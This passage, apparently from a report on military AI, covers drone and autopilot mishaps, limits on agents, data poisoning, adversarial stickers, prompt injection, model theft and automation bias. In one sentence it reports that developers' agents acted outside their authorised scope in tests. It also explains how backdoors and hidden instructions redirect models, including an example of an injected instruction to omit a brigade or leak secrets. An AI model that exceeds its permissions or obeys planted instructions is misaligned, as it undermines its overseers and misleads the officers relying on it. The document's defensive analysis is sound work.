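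Two human pilots stayed on board, ready to take control, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that they never had to. Even if that covers all 21 flights, the sample is small. If the pilots had a 13 percent chance of having to step in on each flight, they would still get through all 21 without doing so about one time in 20. The software also changed along the way, so the flights didn't all test the same version. In Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), Ryan Hefron, the DARPA program manager, said the aim was to show that engineers can test AI safely in air combat. The flights support that modest claim, but they don't establish that the aircraft would be safe without people on board.

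An abrupt switch to a backup is awkward in a dogfight, because the aircraft drops out of the fight each time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design on the same aircraft. Their monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and calculates the smallest safety margin along the way:

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{\theta\in[0,T]}h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}$$

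$\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the aircraft's state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function $h$ measures the margin to a limit, such as height above a minimum altitude, and $h_b$ checks whether the aircraft has reached a condition it can hold, such as level flight, after $T$ seconds. If $h_I(x)$ is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape. The pilot has full control far from any limit, and the software mixes more of the backup command into the pilot's command as the margin shrinks.

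The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, position and the force of turns. The pilot tried to break the limits, and the software kept the aircraft within them every time. This was a harder test of a monitor than waiting for an accidental error. But because a human was flying, the flights don't show how the design would work with a learned controller, which may send commands that no pilot would think to try.

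### Errors inside the limits

A drone could obey every flight limit, staying above its minimum altitude, inside its assigned area and clear of other aircraft, and still fire on a snow-covered bus that its recognition model had labelled a launcher. To prevent the shot, the monitor enforcing those limits would also need a simple, verified rule for recognising a launcher, and nobody can write such a rule.

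A monitor can still enforce limits on where a weapon may fire, for example by blocking a shot into a no-strike zone, but it can't help if the bus is outside the zone. It also relies on its own sensors. If they give it a false position, it will hold a drone inside the wrong area.

A human operator decides on every weapon release from the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). These Collaborative Combat Aircraft will fly alongside crewed jets. In the July 2026 test, one of them, the YFQ-44A, fired an inert missile at a target that existed only in software. The shot tested the missile release and the data link, but gave little evidence about how well the operator or the aircraft would identify a real target.

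### Mishaps in trials

A response that is safe for one vehicle can endanger others. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as relayed by the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Idling is reasonable for a malfunctioning boat on an empty sea, but these boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors raised warnings in a follow-up report.

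Two months later, a drone boat stalled during a separate Navy test off California. While officials worked on a software fault, another drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, built the two boats, and Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat being towed had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention.

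An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both incidents, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so there is no official account of the cause. If the source is right, engineers could have verified each program separately and still missed the communication failure, because it arose where the programs exchanged data.

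The cause of the aircraft mishap is clearer. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, the other Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt. The maker's own account, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed after about six weeks with corrected software.

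The "AI pilot" did not cause this crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles basic flying, while separate mission software chooses manoeuvres and sends commands to the autopilot. Even an AI pilot that makes good decisions depends on that lower layer. The crash resembles the example of the truck on the wet road, since software that has the wrong weight for an aircraft will mispredict how the aircraft responds to the controls.

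Makers reply that trials exist to find faults. When Reuters asked about failures of Anduril's Altius drones, a company spokesperson called them isolated examples across hundreds of tests and said that test failures were "natural – and intentional". Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, similarly said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the drone's crash supported taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations.

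They are right that a program with no failures may be avoiding hard tests. But a failure is only useful if engineers find its cause, correct it and test again. The YFQ-42A program did this and made at least an outline of the process public. Helfrich also said that the program had "pushed the envelope", but that is too favourable a description of a wrong weight calculation just after take-off. Anduril's defence is harder to assess because the company cited more than 2,000 flight hours for the Altius without giving the results, and Reuters couldn't determine how many test flights had failed. The boat incidents also fall short of a well-run trial in one respect, because people and other vessels were within reach when the software failed.

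The setbacks did not delay the aircraft for long. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both types in June 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by December the YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target.

### Limits on agents

Engineers have good equations for flight, so a monitor can predict where a jet will be one second from now. They have no such equations for what happens after a language-model agent sends a message or edits a file, so they mostly limit which actions the agent can take.

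For example, an agent might search for missile launchers and request new satellite images. Its account could let it read the image archive and submit 20 image requests a day, without any access to the target list. The software that carries out the agent's requests has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a written instruction such as "do not edit the target list".

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites these disclosures as evidence that even the developers have not solved how to evaluate such models. The tests concerned cyber capabilities, so they don't indicate how often an agent doing staff work would exceed its permissions. But the developers know their models better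 than a military customer does, and the limits they set still failed. Administrators of a military network should therefore assume that an agent may try actions nobody assigned to it. They can give it a separate account, block its access to networks it doesn't need and keep a way to shut it off that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

Permissions cover single actions, but a series of permitted actions can still cause harm. Twenty permitted image requests for one village could tie up a satellite that another unit urgently needs. Richard and colleagues argue that engineers have to judge an agent by its whole sequence of steps. Agents can also choose their own tools and sources and pass work to other agents that nobody has certified. An agent's equivalent of an operational design domain therefore has to list its tools, data and any other agents it uses, as well as its task. Richard and colleagues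 think that evidence could support confidence in such narrow limits if the methods mature, but they found no support for broad claims about how a whole system will behave.

**Approval** is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. An officer can discard a bad draft but can't take back a fired missile or a secret report sent to the wrong ally. The software can hold such actions until a named person approves them, but if it holds too many, people will approve them without really checking.

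**Logging** records each request, tool, result and approval in a file that the agent can't change. If a truck mislabelled as a launcher ends up on a target list, investigators can trace the error to the step that caused it. A log doesn't prevent the error by itself, and it helps during an operation only if a person or an alarm is monitoring it.

When communications fail, a system's request for approval can't reach anyone. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in military settings. They draw on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits in advance and subordinates act on their own within those limits. They found that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

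Engineers can apply part of that idea by giving each permission its own rule for a lost link. A reconnaissance drone might keep searching for 20 minutes and then fly home, while its permission to fire ends as soon as the link does. An enemy then has a strong reason to jam the link. The July test of the YFQ-44A simulated a strike beyond the line of sight, where the operator's decision travels over such a link. Jamming can stop the aircraft from firing if the Air Force keeps its rule that a human must authorize weapon release. Relaxing the rule would leave the choice of target to software whose mistakes a flight-safety monitor can't detect.

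## Protecting military AI from attack

An enemy can deliberately cause the same errors that snow and sea spray cause. Attackers can tamper with a model while engineers train it, feed it misleading inputs during operations, or copy it and study it in private. They can also break into the network around the model instead of attacking the model itself.

Researchers have demonstrated most attacks on AI models only in laboratories. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a program to test battlefield AI, calls the operational security risks "largely unknown". Published success rates therefore show what an attacker can do in favourable conditions, but are weak evidence of how often an enemy would succeed in war.

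### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. An attacker can do it by adding examples to the training data or changing their labels, without access to the finished model. Attackers can tamper with commercial imagery, text from the open web or the work of outside labelling firms. Wartime retraining is also vulnerable, because the enemy controls part of what the cameras see. Overnight retraining, which helped Maven in Ukraine, leaves little time to check whether the enemy staged a scene.

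A backdoor is the hardest form to detect. An attacker might add a few hundred pictures to the training set, each showing a launcher with a blue square on its roof but labelled "lorry". Training reduces the error on those pictures by linking the square to "lorry". The model still recognises ordinary launchers, so it passes any test whose images lack the square.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoored model in *BadNets* (2017). It misread more than 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. The backdoor survived when they retrained the model for another task, which matters to anyone who builds on a downloaded model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, even though the largest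 trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant subtler behaviour.

Engineers can record where each training example came from, restrict who may change it, and compare labels from independent firms. A trusted test set catches poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but it won't catch a backdoor unless the testers happen to include the trigger.

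### Evasion attacks on sensors

An evasion attack is an input altered so that a trained model misreads it. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the error small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image $x$ to make the same error large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the altered image looking normal to a person.

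Small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. The earlier model gave "launcher" a score of 4 and "lorry" a score of 1, a gap of 3. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and that raising any one pixel by a full unit moves the gap by 0.01, up for some pixels and down for others. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 in the harmful direction moves the gap by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 4. The gap falls to −1, and the screen shows a lorry at 73 percent. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the gap by only about 0.04 because most of the shifts cancel out, so a model that copes well with a dirty lens can still fail against an attacker.

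Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often behave like it when the input changes only slightly. The attacker needs either the model's parameters or a substitute model trained on similar data. A substitute can work because a change that causes errors in one model often causes errors in another.

### Why digital results weaken outdoors

In a digital test, the attacker edits the image after the camera has recorded it, whereas a real enemy has to change the scene itself. A launcher 12 metres long, filmed by a drone at 30 centimetres per pixel, is only 40 pixels long. If the enemy paints it with a pattern of 10-centimetre squares, nine squares blur into each pixel and most of the pattern disappears. The drone also moves, the light changes, and paint rarely has exactly the colour the attacker calculated.

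An attacker can allow for some of this by looking for a pattern that works on average across many views:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes that someone could paint or print, and each $t$ is one combination of angle, distance and light. A pattern that works in many views usually has to be larger and bolder, so a person is more likely to notice it.

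*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) tested whether black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a model classify it as a speed-limit sign. The attack worked in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8 percent of video frames taken from a moving car. The second rate is still high, but the researchers had full access to the model and the sign did not move.

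Adding a second type of sensor makes the attack even harder, because paint that fools a colour camera may not change how an engine's heat appears in a thermal image.

### Why one defence fails against the next attack

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, engineers attack their own model and train it on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

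Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model on small photographs that had been altered to fool it. The model labelled 87 percent of ordinary images correctly and 46 percent of attacked ones. A similar model without this training labelled 95 percent of ordinary images correctly but less than 5 percent of attacked ones. A force that used this defence would have to accept lower accuracy on ordinary images, even if no one ever attacked.

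The protection also covers only changes within the limit $\varepsilon$. Madry's team allowed each colour value to move by up to 8 steps out of 255. A sticker changes far fewer pixels but can move each by more than 200 steps, and the model has never trained on changes that large. Engineers can add stickers to the training, but an attacker can then try projected light or a net.

Other defences make it hard to calculate which change to an input would do the most damage, for example by adding randomness to the model. The weakness often remains, and an attacker can find it by estimating the most damaging change another way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on this effect, and the team broke six completely and one partly. People who know how a defence works should test it by trying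 to beat it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The model receives an officer's request and the attached documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably treat one part as orders and the rest as information. Suppose an agent summarises foreign news pages about troop movements, and one page contains a hidden instruction to leave out a certain brigade. The officer gets a summary that looks complete but omits the brigade. If the agent can also send messages, a hidden instruction could make it send secrets to the wrong address.

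An attacker only has to put text where the agent will find it, and doesn't need to break into anything. That text could be in the captured documents and open web pages that intelligence staff read all day.

Filters and special training block many known attacks but, like the image defences, often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. An enemy who never sees the agent's replies would find it harder to adapt.

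The limits on agents described in the previous section reduce the damage a hidden instruction can do. Engineers can also split the work between two models. The first reads the untrusted pages without access to tools or secrets and fills in a fixed form with a date, a place and a unit number. The second has tools but sees only the form. This stops a hidden instruction from reaching the tools, but the form could still contain a false unit number.

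### Copied models and captured drones

A trained model is stored as a file, which can be stolen. A recognition model with 50 million parameters at two bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, and an intruder with the right access could copy it in seconds. An outsider without access to the file can still send the model many inputs and train an imitation on the outputs. With either the copy or the imitation, the attacker can then search for evasion attacks with unlimited attempts and without setting off alarms.

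Attackers who can only query a model can usually copy it only imperfectly. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer of two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20. One layer is far from a working copy, but OpenAI had meant to keep it secret. To make copying harder, owners can limit the number of queries, return labels without precise scores and watch for unusual patterns of use.

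None of those measures helps once the enemy has the hardware. Cheap drones often crash or get shot down, and one that recognises targets by itself has to carry its model on board. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, and it later displayed an aircraft that it called a copy. That case involved an airframe, not an AI model, and there is no public measurement of how often an enemy recovers a working model from a captured drone.

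Encryption helps protect the model on a captured drone, but the drone must carry the key because it has to unlock the model in flight, even when an enemy is jamming the radio. Designers can keep the key in a chip that erases itself when someone opens the case, or in memory that goes blank when the power fails. They can also load only the targets needed for that mission. A force that expects to lose drones should replace their models often enough that a captured one goes out of date.

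### GARD and SABER

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in 2019, when most defences addressed a single attack. GARD aimed to develop theory and defences that would work against whole classes of attack. Its researchers also released shared tools, including a test platform called Armory and a set of photographs of printed patches in public places. These let teams test their defences against each other's attacks.

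GARD worked mainly on models. Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack complete ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the program, said the usual focus on the model was too narrow. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process. Elsewhere, DARPA quoted him as saying that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine these attacks to cause harm on the battlefield.

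The program has four stages over about two years. The first is four months of planning. In the second, the red team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, which also set baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. The third repeats the work with drones, and the fourth turns the lessons into written tactics and procedures.

Two of SABER's design choices address the weaknesses of laboratory studies. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers in those studies had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. First, SABER will give the red team different amounts of information about the target to measure how much that access matters. Second, the team must consider several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)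 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. The public descriptions of SABER report no results.

Two vehicle types are a small sample. Bastian also said that industry red teams focus on language models and neglect the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems, so SABER may be the only public source of such measurements for some time.

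### A command network with the basics missing

An attacker who can log in to a military system as an ordinary user has little need to fool its AI with stickers. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) network connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms, and had a version in a field test eight weeks later.

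On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," she wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). She added that the Army couldn't verify the security of the software itself.

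Each complaint concerned a basic protection:

- **Access control** limits what each person can open. In the prototype, any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- **Logging** of users' actions was absent, so nobody could have traced misuse.
- **Code review** looks for flaws before software goes into use. The platform hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

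The three gaps make one another worse. A thief with one logged-in device could have read everything on the network, and investigators would have had no record of what he took. He could also have changed the reports that AI tools use, and staff wouldn't have known which ones to distrust. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as very high risk. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quoted her complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

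The figure of 200 flaws may overstate the risk, because scanners report many possible faults that no attacker could use. People therefore have to assess what the scanners find. The missing access limits and logs are more serious because they affected the whole platform.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. That may well be true, but the memo covered the complete system, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort the flaws and reduce the risks. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Garciga said the developers had fixed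 most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

These replies are plausible, but they come from the people responsible for the system and don't include a retest showing that access limits and logs now work. The Army was satisfied enough to proceed. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced in June that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery after trials with two divisions, with Anduril in charge of the shared data layer.

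By August the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering operations, and that they had turned away vendors who couldn't meet the requirements. Army Cyber Command had tested the defences over the past year. In one trial, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for an intrusion.

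This answers the complaint about outside code better than the first replies did, although it still relies on officials' accounts. An enemy who learns what triggers automatic isolation could also make the network shut off a healthy application during a battle.

Security also has to suit the people using it. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login and further checks in the background.

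### Answers more sensitive than their sources

Access control normally protects individual documents, but an AI system can combine harmless documents into a sensitive answer. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example in November 2026. An organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans, and protects each properly. Someone then asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The system's answer is a list of military weak points that no single document contained.

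Lee's company sells security software, and he didn't cite an actual case. Still, the problem is real and hard to separate from the benefit. Commanders buy systems like NGC2 to bring scattered information together, which would also make the systems valuable to an intruder with a stolen login.

DoD (2025), the department's guide to AI cybersecurity, recommends that staff review an AI system's outputs at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorisation, and decide whether it needs a higher security category. Users can ask revealing new questions between reviews, so the software also needs controls while it runs. It can label an answer at least as strictly as the most sensitive source behind it, limit which datasets one request may combine, and record every request. The labelling rule alone would fail in Lee's example, where the answer is more sensitive than any of its four sources.

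### Authority to operate

An authority to operate is the formal approval that lets software run on a government network. The system's owner first rates the harm that would follow if information leaked, was corrupted or became unavailable. The rating determines which protections the system needs. Engineers put them in place, assessors check them, and an authorising official such as Chiulli decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The department's guide applies the same process to AI. Owners can adapt the protections and explain why, but they can't skip steps.

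An authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. If a developer releases a new version of its model every three months, the reviewed version will be five versions out of date by the end of a 15-month review. The Pentagon has a 30-day deadline for adopting new models, so staff have to choose between an approved old model and a new one whose changes nobody has reviewed.

A vendor can add AI features to a product after an organization has approved it. Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent told MeriTalk about a hotel business where staff uploaded sensitive personnel records through WhatsApp. The hotel business had approved WhatsApp, but not the AI assistant that Meta later added to it.

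Continuous authorisation is meant to close this gap. The official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and updates that pass the agreed checks can then go into use without a full new review. Congress has put this into law, along with reciprocity, where one service accepts another's approval. War on the Rocks describes reciprocity as "largely aspirational" so far.

The arrangement works better for ordinary software than for models. A scanner can search new code for known faults, but a model update may change billions of parameters without changing any code. The scanner would miss a backdoor hidden in those parameters, so the automatic checks also have to test how the model performs on old tasks and responds to new attacks. The update system also becomes a valuable target, because an intruder who controls it could send out tampered software that looks approved.

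### The 2026 defence act and the new software rules

Congress addressed several of these risks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the department 180 days to put in place an AI security policy, which must cover prompt injection, model theft, tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in saved model files, among other threats. Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on existing weaknesses, including the risks of AI tools that staff use without permission.

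Contractors hold many of the models, so U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for their contracts to include security requirements covering training data and model parameters as well as code. The most capable systems should get the strictest protection, similar to that for national security systems. But Congress also told the department to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, which leaves officials free to accept weaker protection in exchange for speed. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) adds AI to the annual cybersecurity training for troops and civilian staff.

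Section 1532 bans the department and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and names DeepSeek, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The Secretary can grant exceptions, for instance for research. A ban by origin makes sense where tests can't rule out a backdoor, but it doesn't protect an American model that trained on poisoned web pages. (The department has also labelled the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that a later section covers.)

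The Pentagon's software rules followed in September 2026. *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026) tells the services to treat their automated build-and-release systems as critical infrastructure, with their own authorisation and monitoring. Testers must accept validated automatic test results, security scans and data from live use as evidence, and continuous authorisation depends on that evidence. The rules exempt software funded with research and prototype money until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype that soldiers try out in the field, as they did with NGC2, could therefore be exempt at the stage when Chiulli found the worst gaps.

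The same document covers code written with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that developers must treat such code as "unverified input" and remain responsible for it. The code goes through the same security tests as human work, and a person must approve any change to a function that affects safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used. This record extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that administrators can use to find every affected system when a component is faulty. Staff may not put non-public code into AI tools that the department hasn't approved.

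Human approval is a weak check on AI-written code, because AI can write code far faster than anyone can read it. If researchers find a backdoor in a coding model two years from now, the services could at least use the record of which models were used to find the programs that model helped write.

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July 2026, with a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The committee draft it was based on also included a framework for faster security authorisation of AI models, MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported. The Senate committee's version would make all the services follow the same authorisation process, which could make reciprocity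 happen in practice, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. In late November the two committees' leaders were still negotiating a joint text, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

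## When operators trust AI too much or too little

A military AI system that copes with snow and keeps intruders out can still fail when a person wrongly accepts or rejects its output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse."

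Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to misuse. The CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a box that the software has wrongly drawn around a bus, and an error of omission by passing over a launcher because the software has not drawn a box around it.

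Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An overworked analyst may follow a tool he distrusts because he has no time for anything else. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust should also be specific, so an analyst who trusts Maven to find tanks in a desert should trust it less after a snowfall.

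*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reports that few US military research programs on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability. Those features help, but people bring different attitudes to the same system. In a survey of 18,000 adults that the paper cites, 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent of Americans. But in another study it cites, Americans had the most positive view of robots, so such surveys are a poor guide to how a crew will treat a particular tool.

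### When checking improves the result

Suppose an AI system is right with probability $a$. The operator corrects a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overrides a share $w$ of its correct outputs. The probability that the final answer is right is

$$A = a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

The table applies this formula to three operators, with illustrative values for $w$ and $c$.

| Operator | $w$ | $c$ | AI alone 60% right | AI alone 85% right | AI alone 95% right |
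|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.05 | 0.5 | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| Accepts almost everything | 0.01 | 0.1 | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| Distrustful | 0.2 | 0.6 | 72% | 77% | 79% |

The distrustful operator catches the most errors but still does badly with the 85 percent system. In 1,000 outputs, the system makes 150 errors, and he corrects 90 of them. But he also overrides 170 of the 850 correct outputs, so he adds more errors than he removes.

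Checking beats the AI alone only if the corrected errors outnumber the spoiled answers, which means

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on the 85 percent system's results, an operator must be about 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The careful operator, with a ratio of 10, improves them, while the distrustful operator, with a ratio of 3, makes them worse. For a 95 percent system the threshold rises to 19, and all three operators make the results worse, although the one who accepts almost everything lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. For a 60 percent system, about Maven's accuracy on tanks in the 2024 figures, the threshold is 1.5 and even the distrustful operator helps. Operators therefore need to know how accurate the system is in the conditions they face, but after a distribution shift they may not have been told.

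The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a false target is ten times as bad as rejecting a real one, the threshold for the 85 percent system drops from 5.7 to about 0.57, and the distrustful operator becomes worth having. The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, which is true when the only options are friend and enemy, but not when there are ten types of vehicle.

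In practice $c$ also depends on $a$, because people check less when a system is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found that participants made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model makes fewer errors, but operators are more likely to miss each one.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known military case of automation bias involved the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which used programmed rules rather than machine learning. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by speed, location and other signals. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

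In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the first shooting. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado jet approached on its way back to base in Kuwait. The Patriot sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and no valid reply came. The software then classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path matched very broad criteria for such missiles. The crew had about a minute to decide and no direct link to battalion headquarters. They fired, and both airmen died. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

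On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Kahn and colleagues trace the crews' behaviour to earlier Army decisions. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the training said it relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War, although analysts have since disputed how many missiles it hit. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to approve the shot, and the operator accepted a wrong identification.

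Approval was especially risky because real missiles were rare. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the software had misread only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false tracks alongside the nine real ones. The board blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that didn't suit the mission.

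### How the Navy ran a similar system

The Navy's Aegis system defends ships in much the same way. Both systems can identify a track, recommend a shot or fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compared them to find out why two organisations used similar technology so differently.

In its doctrine, the Navy preferred that people make the decisions. Several qualified sailors helped identify each radar track, and they could do the work by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Crews could also switch on automatic functions separately, for example letting Aegis send identification queries while they assigned the identities themselves. In training, the Navy warned sailors that the equipment could fail. According to a 1991 manual, a missing reply to an identification query might mean faulty equipment, and sailors should send aircraft to look at the contact if they had time.

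A disaster also occurred under this approach on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. That could be disuse, but they write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, the sailors misread the system under stress rather than weighing its output and rejecting it.

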